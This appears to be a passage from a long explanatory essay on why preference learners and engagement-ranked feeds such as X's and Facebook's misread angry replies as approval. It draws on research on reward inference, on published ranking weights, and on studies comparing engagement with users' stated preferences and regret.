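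The learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Suppose Dana's app keeps its "not interested" button in a menu she has never opened. A learner that assumes she considered the button and rejected it will count her reply as further evidence that she wanted the post there.

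Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid-like worlds. Most of the time, a wrong list of options did not change the robot's decisions. In the worst cases, though, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth, because it wrongly assumed that the person could have picked the best option and so treated their failure to pick it as a rejection.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. In the invented example, a reply followed by a like leaves only a 5% chance of disapproval, because the like is strong evidence of approval. Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent once the person's attitude is known. For a click and a reply, it gives an 81% chance of disapproval. But if the user has to open a thread before she can reply, every reply comes with a click, so the click adds no information and the right figure is still 68%. Jeon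 and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of people may do worse than a designer who writes the goals down by hand.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot, in general, rule out the more far-fetched of these explanations by preferring the simplest one.

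A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person values each outcome. The planner turns those values into actions, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, including errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. But any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. Even perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every possible situation would not show which reward function is theirs.

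Armstrong and Mindermann then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this standard, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. For Dana, they would be:

- She values nothing, and replies to insults as a reflex.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational about it.
- She values the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly irrational about it.

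Each of these explanations requires a description of Dana's behaviour plus a line or two of code. A believable account of her would also have to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this takes a much longer program. The explanation that Dana values exactly what she does is close to the assumption that users want whatever they engage with. It fits all her records perfectly, as it would any user's.

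Even if the learner could discard the absurd explanations, it could not distinguish a person's values from their exact reverse. If we change the sign of every value in any believable account and add a step to the planner that changes the signs back, the new account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer.

In poker, opposite goals can lead to the same move. Suppose Alice holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. Dana's reply can be read in a similar way. She may enjoy quarrels and know how to prolong one, or she may want the insults to stop and mistakenly believe that replying will stop them.

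The theorem is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a strange language in which Dana's true values have the shortest description. It also covers only what behaviour and simplicity can establish on their own, and people routinely guess each other's wishes with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) complain, with some justification, that Armstrong and Mindermann never say what these assumptions might be.

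### When the learner knows about the bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) supplies one such assumption, that people give in to temptation in a predictable way. In its model, a reward d steps in the future counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. An impatient person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Similarly, Dana may resolve at breakfast to stay out of arguments, but late in the evening find replying the most attractive option.

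The main example is an imaginary diner observed on three outings. On two of them, the diner eats at a donut shop. On the other, the diner takes a long detour that avoids passing a donut shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A learner that ignores temptation infers that the diner prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The model that allows for temptation estimates the diner's tastes and impatience together, and gives a 59% probability that the diner prefers the café, since someone who really preferred donuts would have no reason to walk round the shop.

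Fifty people saw the same three outings, and 54% of them agreed with the model. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from an even split. The example shows that a plausible assumption about psychology can outweigh a simple count of choices, but three outings are too few to settle the question. Muting the word "nurses" or deleting the app for a weekend might be the social network equivalent of the detour. One such act could reveal more about what Dana endorses than a hundred replies, though a learner that only counts engagement would probably record it as less activity.

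A known bias can help a learner infer what people value. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and measured how well a learner recovered their values. Nearly every kind of bias, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the learner modelled the bias correctly. For example, a sensible driver may merge the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed will swerve into the wrong lane to gain a few seconds. In the invented table, replies are informative because the user is five times as likely to reply when she disapproves. If she replied equally often to everything, a learner could infer nothing about her attitude from her replies.

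The benefit depends on whether the learner models the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated systematically biased people as rational but noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in contrived cases a tiny error in a learner's model of how people behave can produce a huge error in what it infers they value. They also prove that if behaviour meets a certain condition, the average error about values grows at most in proportion to the error about behaviour. In their experiments, which included people playing a moon-landing video game, small errors about behaviour did not lead to large errors about values.

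The condition is roughly that once an action starts to become less likely as an item's value rises, it cannot become more likely again. Likes probably meet this condition, since people like a post more readily the more they value it, but replies probably don't. Suppose Dana replies to 5% of the posts she hates, 1% of those she is indifferent to and 3% of those she loves. As value rises, her chance of replying falls and then climbs again, so a reply rate of 3% could indicate either love or moderate dislike. Hong and colleagues did not study comments, but their reassuring results seem not to apply to them.

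### What breaks the tie

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem, in which two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person's past, but the person would want different things done in each. A method that relies only on the record must choose with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100%, so in at least one it will be wrong at least half the time. To do better, the learner needs information that would differ between the worlds, or a good reason to rule one out.

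A second signal can help if it combines value and provocation in different proportions than clicks do. Suppose that people like post A 4% of the time and post B 6% of the time, and assume that likes depend on value alone, on the same scale as clicks. The difference in the log-odds of a like is −0.43, so A is worth 0.43 less than B, which reverses the order that clicks gave. Since clicks put A ahead by 0.81, A must be more provoking by 1.24. Shares would add nothing if they depended on value and provocation in the same way as clicks. The result depends entirely on the assumption about likes, and statistical models that use such an "anchor" need a well-chosen one.

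Assumptions about psychology can also turn existing data into evidence. A learner might assume that anger fades overnight while value lasts. If only 8% of people click on A when they first see it the next morning, and B stays at 10%, the learner infers that A is worth about 0.24 less than B and that provocation accounted for the rest of the clicks. But interest in news also fades overnight. A learner that didn't account for this would underrate a report on a hospital scandal because it was a day old.

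The platform can also test for confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against what one already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making a person's favourite option fail several times in a row. A biased person tends to persist with that option after an unbiased one would have given up. The test can fail when the bias does not depend on the person's beliefs. It is also unpleasant for users, since a video app would have to deliberately show them a run of bad videos.

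Asking is usually simpler, but a platform can't put a question after every post. Jeon and colleagues' rule is to ask where the answer should reduce uncertainty the most, after allowing for the user's time. In the invented example, asking whether the user approved would be useful after a click, when the chance of disapproval is 46%, but almost pointless after a like, when it is 1%.

An answer is still only evidence of what someone wants. As Lyngs and colleagues note, what people say they want depends partly on when they are asked, and there is no formula for deciding which moment should count. Dana might ask for more of the argument at eleven at night and none of it at breakfast. The wording of the question matters too. The journalist who monitors a hostile outlet would answer no to "Do you agree with this post?" and yes to "Should we keep showing you this outlet?"

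## How feeds turn angry replies into more of the same

When Dana replies to an insult, the feed wrongly treats her reply as a sign that she wants to see more insults. Her reply raises the predicted chance that she will answer the next one, so similar posts score higher and more of them reach the top of her feed. She answers some of them, and the platform logs those replies too.

On X, a reply can affect this loop both when the system gathers posts and when it scores them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code that X published in August 2026, describes how the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. A model called Phoenix finds others by comparing a numerical profile of the user, based partly on recent activity, with profiles of posts. The system then scores the candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. Dana's reply can therefore bring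 more posts about nurses into the pool and raise their scores.

Some users notice the pattern. Young people who took part in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described how platforms treated any engagement as interest and showed them more of the same, even when they had acted out of disagreement or concern, or to support someone. They could not see the software, so their accounts are better evidence of how users experience the loop than of how it works.

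### When the loop grows

Showing Dana more insults will normally produce more replies, but more replies need not further raise the predicted chance that she answers any one insult. Suppose she sees 20 insults in a week and answers three, a rate of 15%. The next week the feed shows her 40 and she answers six. The rate is the same, so an accurate model would keep predicting 15%. The number of insults would level off at whatever the feed shows someone with a 15% chance of replying, which may already be far more than she would choose.

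Suppose Dana replies angrily to posts that insult nurses, and her feed then shows her more of them. The loop continues if this exposure makes her reply more often, which may happen once strangers start answering her. It also continues if the model finds other subjects that anger her. For example, it may show her posts that insult teachers, and she may reply to those too.

Engineers describe such loops by their gain, here the number of extra insults next week for each extra insult this week. If the gain is 0.5, eight extra insults lead to four more the week after, then two, then one, for a total of about 16 before the effect fades. If the gain is 1.2, eight lead to nearly ten, then to more than eleven, and the number keeps growing until the feed is full or Dana gives up. Boredom lowers the gain, as do limits on how many similar posts a feed may show.

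### How X scores a post

The version of X's code from May 2026 showed how the system was built, and the August release added the weights it ran on. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied them from X's public repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. The main ones were:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
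| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) and the Business Insider report it summarises all give the same weights for likes and replies.

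X makes one exception, for users who follow each other, whom it calls mutuals. The reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

Two posts are candidates for a place in Dana's feed. The pleasant one has a 10% chance of a like from her and a 0.4% chance of a reply. The provoking one has a 1% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that she presses "not interested". These probabilities are invented, and the scores leave out the other actions and some later adjustments.

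| Post | From likes | From replies | From "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Provoking | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 5 × 0.03 = 0.150 | −43.2 × 0.001 = −0.043 | 0.112 |
| Congenial, from a mutual | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 20 × 0.004 = 0.080 | 0 | 0.130 |

The feed ranks the provoking post above the congenial one, even though Dana is only a tenth as likely to like it. The congenial post ranks higher only if it comes from someone who follows Dana back.

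The result is sensitive to the smallest probability in the example. If the chance of "not interested" were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the provoking post would score 0.069 and drop just below the congenial one. The penalty can therefore stop the loop if people press the button. Dana has never opened the menu that contains it, so her history gives the model little basis for predicting that she will press it. Without the penalty, the provoking post would score 0.155.

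X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If a stranger wrote the provoking post, its score would fall to 0.084, still above 0.070. When several posts by one author compete, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. This would lower the scores of additional posts by the stranger who insulted nurses, but not of posts by other people who write the same thing. A final step penalises posts that are too similar to one another, whoever wrote them.

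### Why a reply is not worth ten likes

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight in the August release multiplies the model's prediction of what one particular viewer will do. The formula doesn't count what other people have already done, so many readers were wrong to divide one weight by another and conclude that a reply was worth ten likes, or that a single report cancelled 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). If a post has 10,000 angry replies, they add nothing directly to its score. It scores well for Dana only if the model predicts that she will reply too, though the other replies may contribute to that prediction.

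The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much X values an action. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both an action's value and how often it happens. Suppose the average post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Likes then add 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to its score, and replies add the same amount, 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. A large weight on replies may therefore only offset their rarity.

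But that doesn't help Dana, because a weight set for average posts is far too high for a post that gets six times the usual number of replies, if most of them are furious.

The weights also influence what people write. Hutchinson's article presents them as a guide to posting, and Foreground Digital advises authors to write posts that people will forward and to avoid annoying anyone. A less scrupulous author could use the same table as a reason to write insults. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that people could use the code to game the system.

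### Users' values and what X amplified

The code shows that angry replies can raise a post's score, but not how often this happens or to whom. The most direct evidence comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's software selects and ranks.

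The researchers used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring, hedonism and the preservation of nature. Participants answered a survey about how much each value mattered to them. A language model trained on human judgments then estimated which values each post expressed, with an adjustment for the frequent disagreement among human judges.

Epstein and colleagues measured amplification by estimating how the values in a post from an account a participant followed affected its chance of being promoted into "For You". X gave the biggest boost to posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable, concern for humanity at large and protecting nature.

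For each participant, the team then ranked the 19 values by personal importance and by amplification, and compared the two rankings. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. They made the same comparison for the posts people followed, liked, reposted and replied to.

| Users' own values compared with values in | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
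|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.302 | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts that X amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they reposted | not given | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | not given | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | not given | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that suited their values, but X had a slight tendency to pick the posts that suited those values less. A correlation of −0.150 means, roughly, that X's ranking of any two of the 19 values is the reverse of the user's about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Democrats the figure is about 58%.

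Participants did not seem to realise this. When asked which values they thought X amplified, both Democrats and Republicans named values that, on average, aligned slightly with their own.

A second, preregistered study (the team fixed its analysis in advance) found nearly the same correlation for Democrats, at −0.199, but a slightly positive one for Republicans, at 0.037. The misalignment is therefore well supported for Democrats, while the two studies together suggest a correlation close to zero for Republicans.

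### Did the replies cause it?

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies pulled X's feed away from users' values. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, so a feed that learned only from likes and reposts should have favored such posts too. Replies didn't follow that pattern, and X weighted them heavily even though they made up only 6.8% of engagement. The researchers cite a ratio of up to 27 to 1 between the weights for replies and likes, based on the 2023 code. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists those weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

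By a rough calculation, replies can supply much of the total score despite being rare. Suppose the model's predictions match how often people act, and that 6.8% of engagement is replies and the other 93.2% is likes. Replies would then supply about two-thirds of the total score under the 2023 weights and about 42% under those of August 2026.

Members of the team call the weight on replies "the smoking gun" in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, but the paper describes the findings only as consistent with the loop and leaves the causal test to future work.

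That caution is justified because the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable value labels, from only 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding is based on about 65 of them. The researchers also recorded engagement during the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so these replies cannot have shaped the feeds in the study. They can only indicate what participants usually do. One day is also too short to tell whether the loop grows or fades, although the paper refers to "runaway feedback loops".

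Cause and effect could also run the other way, with Democrats replying to more posts that clash with their values because X shows them more of those posts. If X promoted posts about tradition and rules to everybody, perhaps because such posts were popular across the platform, people who care most about nature and distant strangers would get a poorly matched feed even if they had never replied to anything. The paper has some evidence for this, since posts that attracted a lot of engagement from users in general matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the partisan gap might come from a larger supply of right-wing posts or from a difference in how people react, and that more research would be needed to tell.

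The study did not measure anger either. A Democrat who ranks tradition low may still enjoy a post about a village festival, a post the study would count as misaligned. The amplification figures also cover only posts from accounts that people follow, so they would leave out the stranger who insulted nurses and may understate how much unwelcome material reaches the feed.

Stanford HAI's summary *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates a study's result when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. The study found this only for replies, and on average only for Democrats. According to the summary, the team has also built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values.

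A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Gauthier and colleagues assigned some users of X to the algorithmic feed and others to a chronological one. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more, shifted towards conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people in the other direction had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. So the feed can change which accounts people follow, and those accounts keep supplying posts after people leave the algorithmic feed. This is also a feedback loop, but it works through the accounts people follow. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it cannot show how much the weight the algorithm gives to replies contributed. To measure that, X could lower the weight for a random group of users and see whether they got fewer posts that made them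 angry.

### X's boost for friends

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that X had made a "small tweak" to its formula to show people's posts to their mutuals more often, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Bier said the system had lacked data on who was friends with whom, which had made the replies under a post feel like a battleground among strangers.

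In August, after the study by Epstein and colleagues had appeared and Bier had left the job, Bier described the same change as a remedy for rage bait. In a statement that 404 Media quotes, Bier wrote that the "reply predictor" had been the largest contributor to people seeing rage bait, and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which reduced rage bait about tenfold.

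The first half of this statement is valuable because in it a former executive confirms that the loop existed and that the company knew about it. Outside researchers could only infer both.

The second half of Bier's claim is harder to assess. The published code adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase to 20, while a 15-fold increase would bring it to 75. Bier may have meant 15 points, or X may have changed the number between July and August. Bier also didn't define rage bait or provide any data.

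The boost raises the scores of friends' posts without lowering those of strangers' provoking posts, so a tenfold reduction in rage bait would be surprisingly large. If ten of the 35 posts in a feed were rage bait, friends' posts would have to displace nine of them. That might happen for someone with hundreds of mutuals who post often, but it is unlikely for someone with five. The feedback loop could reduce rage bait further, since people who see fewer insults have fewer to answer, and the predicted chance that they will reply might then fall. But nobody outside X has measured the effect.

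The boost also applies to angry replies. Suppose the provoking post in the worked example came from Dana's cousin, a mutual, who likes to needle her about her union. Its score would be 0.005 + 20 × 0.03 − 0.043 = 0.562, about five times what it would get without the boost. The formula gives a quarrel with him four times the weight of a quarrel with a stranger, whether quarrels with family are better or worse.

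X has kept adjusting the weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December 2026 it had raised the weight on a like to 0.708 and moved the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72 in several steps. If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, the congenial post would now score 0.091 and the provoking one 0.101, a lead about a quarter as large as in August.

Mick describes another change that addresses the cause more directly. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and says that for these posts "predicted replies are not counted" in the ranking. The label would take 0.150 points from the provoking post, putting it below zero and at the bottom of the feed. Mick could not confirm that this change is in effect, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

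The label may also miss the posts that matter most to Dana. A post that ends "Agree or disagree? Tell me below!" is easy to recognise as fishing for replies, but the stranger who called nurses lazy and overpaid didn't ask for any. X has a separate label for insults aimed at people, and Mick reports that posts with it never reach the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow the author. It is unclear whether an insult to a whole profession qualifies.

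### Facebook's "angry" reaction

Facebook had a similar problem years earlier with emoji reactions, which look much easier to interpret than replies. It added these reactions, including a red "angry" face, to its like button in 2016. From 2017, Facebook counted each one, including "angry", as worth five likes, according to a Washington Post analysis of leaked company documents summarised in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

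Facebook's researchers found that its feed ranking favoured posts that drew emoji reactions, especially angry ones. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes in 2018, then to one and a half likes in 2020, and to zero that September.

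Two hypothetical posts illustrate what the cuts did. The first has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of an angry face. The second has a 20% chance of a like and no other reactions. A like is worth 1 point, so the second post always scores 0.20.

| Weight on "angry" | Score of the enraging post | Which post comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | The enraging post |
| 4 | 0.24 | The enraging post |
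| 1.5 | 0.115 | The liked post |
| 0 | 0.04 | The liked post |

The first cut, from 5 to 4, would have made no difference to the order here.

Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero rather than a negative number, which seems sensible because readers who value the report on the hospital may also press the angry face. At zero, their reaction no longer helps the report, but it doesn't count against it.

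A feed that stops rewarding one angry signal still rewards the others. Someone who presses the angry face may also write a comment and spend several minutes reading the thread. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long a person will look at a post among the significant predictions behind the current feed. Users can press "Show less", which temporarily lowers the scores of that post and others like it.

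## How far engagement departs from stated preference and regret

Dana regretted her evening by breakfast, but the platform has no record of that. To find out how common such regret is, researchers have to ask people. They can show someone a post and ask whether they want more like it, ask after the person closes the app whether they regret the session, or compare how long the person meant to stay with how long they stayed.

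These methods can produce different results for the same session. Someone who spends an hour looking at friends' baby photographs may say they wanted to see each one and still regret the session because it ended at one in the morning. A journalist who monitors a hostile outlet may dislike every item but stay exactly as long as planned and regret nothing.

### Asking about each tweet

The best evidence on outrage comes from asking people about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed, shuffled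 the two sets together, and asked the participant about each tweet.

Participants judged which emotions each tweet's author was expressing and reported how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet was hostile to the author's opponents and how it affected their opinion of each side. For every tweet, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see "tweets like" it on Twitter.

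Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological timeline. But when people were asked what they wanted, the algorithm's tweets scored only very slightly higher overall, and its political tweets scored lower. The algorithm should have had a large lead if time spent were a good guide to what people say they want. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

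| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time, but the reader would prefer it only about 45% of the time. For tweets in general, the reader would prefer the algorithm's choice about 52% of the time.

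The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). They also felt a little happier, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. The team had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back.

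Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to what they would have seen anyway. Since its political choices were unpopular, it presumably did better with other subjects, such as jokes and sport. A company would be overreacting if it concluded from these results that engagement ranking fails in general, but if it ignored them, it would keep promoting political tweets that its users said they wanted less than the ones they would otherwise have seen.

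Milli and colleagues compared timelines, not individual clicks, so their results don't show how often a person replied to a tweet and then said they didn't want to see it. They also didn't test whether anger made the political tweets unwelcome. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect record of deliberate choice, because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them.

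### A timeline ranked by the answers

The team then used the answers to simulate a different timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. If a participant said yes to six tweets, no to six and was indifferent to eight, the new timeline would contain the six they said yes to and a random four of the eight they were indifferent to.

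These timelines contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and hostile, but almost all of that drop came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The new timelines did not differ measurably from the algorithm's in their effect on people's opinions of the two sides.

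A feed based on what people say they want would probably stop showing Dana the post about lazy nurses, which would be an improvement. It might well keep a post that mocks people who write such things. This fits the evidence on sharing, where people mostly seemed to agree with the attacks they passed on. Asking people what they want mainly removes the outrage they would rather not feel, which is only some of it.

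Reflection sometimes reduces prejudice. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Perhaps people are embarrassed to find that they favour their own race but comfortable favouring their own party.

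In a variant of the simulation, the researchers broke ties by choosing the least hostile tweets instead of choosing at random. In the example above, the last four places would go to the least hostile of the eight tweets the participant was indifferent about. The change greatly reduced hostility to opponents without showing people more from their own side. The reduction came from a rule the researchers chose and applied where users had no strong view.

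All of these timelines drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and an engagement algorithm picked half of them. A participant who would have welcomed a civil argument from the other side may not have had one among those tweets. A real platform could pick from thousands of posts, and the results would be hard to predict from this simulation.

### Wanting reliable news and clicking on the other kind

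Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) reached a more hopeful result about political variety in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a smaller study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed.

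The participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but they had engaged with those posts no more than with the low-quality ones. The low-quality group included unreliable outlets, conspiracy theories and fiercely partisan pages, so the result is relevant to outrage but doesn't isolate its effect. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

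These figures don't measure how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it, so they kept only participants who had engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave it no more than one coin. They excluded the four who showed no such mismatch.

In the interviews, each participant designed a news feed for a fictional young liberal activist, undecided voter or conservative. They chose from 15 posts and explained their choices. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking even less than randomly shuffled feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources at the top than the engagement ranking did, and were about as politically mixed.

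Milli and colleagues' participants had removed their opponents, so the two studies appear to disagree, but their tasks were quite different. Kim and colleagues asked people to name the values that should guide the feed before they chose anything, and supplied a deliberately balanced set of posts. They also had people choose for someone else, to discourage answers that would make the person choosing look good. That may have introduced a new distortion, since people are often more high-minded when choosing for others.

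### Do people dislike half of what they click on?

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger gap. It claims that in studies of online news reading and Spotify listening, users disliked half of the content they clicked on. It cites one source for each, and the two sources measured different things.

The music source is *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations* (Wen, Yang and Estrin, 2019), which used records of Spotify sessions and of short videos from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its code counts an item as negative if the user started it and then skipped it. Because the records contain skips and completions but no opinions, "disliked" here means "skipped".

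Spotify listeners had a 48.6% chance of skipping a song before it ended, according to Netimperative's *Quarter of Spotify tracks skipped in first five seconds* (2014). Paul Lamere, who did the analysis, points out in Music Machinery's *The Skip* (2014) that people skip songs they have just heard as well as songs they don't like. He also found that listeners skip more when they are paying attention to the music than when it is in the background, so a high skip rate can be a sign of an interested listener.

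Skipping a song is more like giving it a thumbs-down than a thumbs-up. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) describes a model trained on data from the radio service Pandora, where listeners could do all three. The model learned a numerical profile for each action. On a scale where 1 means that two profiles point in the same direction, skips scored 0.82 against thumbs-down and 0.16 against thumbs-up. However, some listeners may give a song a thumbs-up and then skip it.

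For news, Maghakian's team cites a 2018 laboratory study by Hongyu Lu, Min Zhang and Shaoping Ma of how readers' liking for an article changed after they read it. *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, a follow-up a year later by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, shows in more detail how this happens. They gave 32 people lists of articles from a Chinese news app. Three experts had sorted the articles into high and low quality. After clicking on an article, participants rated how much they expected to like it before it appeared, then how much they liked it once they had finished.

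People clicked on about 36% of the low-quality articles they were shown and 31% of the high-quality ones, apparently because the low-quality headlines were more persuasive. Before reading, they expected to like the low-quality articles 0.32 standard deviations less than the high-quality ones. After reading, the difference had grown to 0.74.

The follow-up confirms that clicks can favour articles that people end up liking less. No single percentage is likely to hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose to make 30% of the listed articles low quality, and a higher share would have led to more disappointed clicks. "Half" is best treated as a loose figure from particular settings, and for music it doesn't measure dislike.

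Disappointment also differs from outrage. The readers in the laboratory clicked because a headline promised more than the article delivered, and they would probably have skipped the article if they had known. Dana could tell how insulting the thread was before she opened it, and a hate-reader knows even better what to expect.

The difference affects what a platform can do. Many companies count a click as meaningful only if the person stays for at least 30 seconds. Lu and colleagues found that people spent less time on low-quality articles and read less of them, so this threshold would weed out many disappointed clicks. It would not filter out Dana's click, because Dana stayed in the thread for several minutes and came back twice.

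People sometimes carry on with something after realising they don't want it, which Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call "tolerance" in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, they found that tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. On shopping and video platforms, users who showed more of it also tended to become less active. Their examples, which are videos that turn out to be dull and products that people look at without buying, involve little anger.

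### Regret after a session

Regret over a whole session is easier to link to the session's length than to its content. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. An app on their phones detected when they left a social media app and asked them to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it had been, and whether they had stayed for less or more time than they intended. Participants rated 1,445 sessions.

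The average regret score was 3.46, a little below the middle of the scale. Sessions were usually short, with a median of 1.4 minutes. People tended to regret longer sessions more, but session length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in regret (a correlation of 0.20), compared with about 23% for the gap between intended and actual time (a correlation of 0.48).

When the researchers put both viewing time and the gap between intended and actual viewing time into the same statistical model, the coefficient for the gap fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.72, while the coefficient for viewing time halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. People seem to feel little regret about an hour of videos if they had set that hour aside, but they can feel a good deal about ten minutes if they had meant to watch for two.

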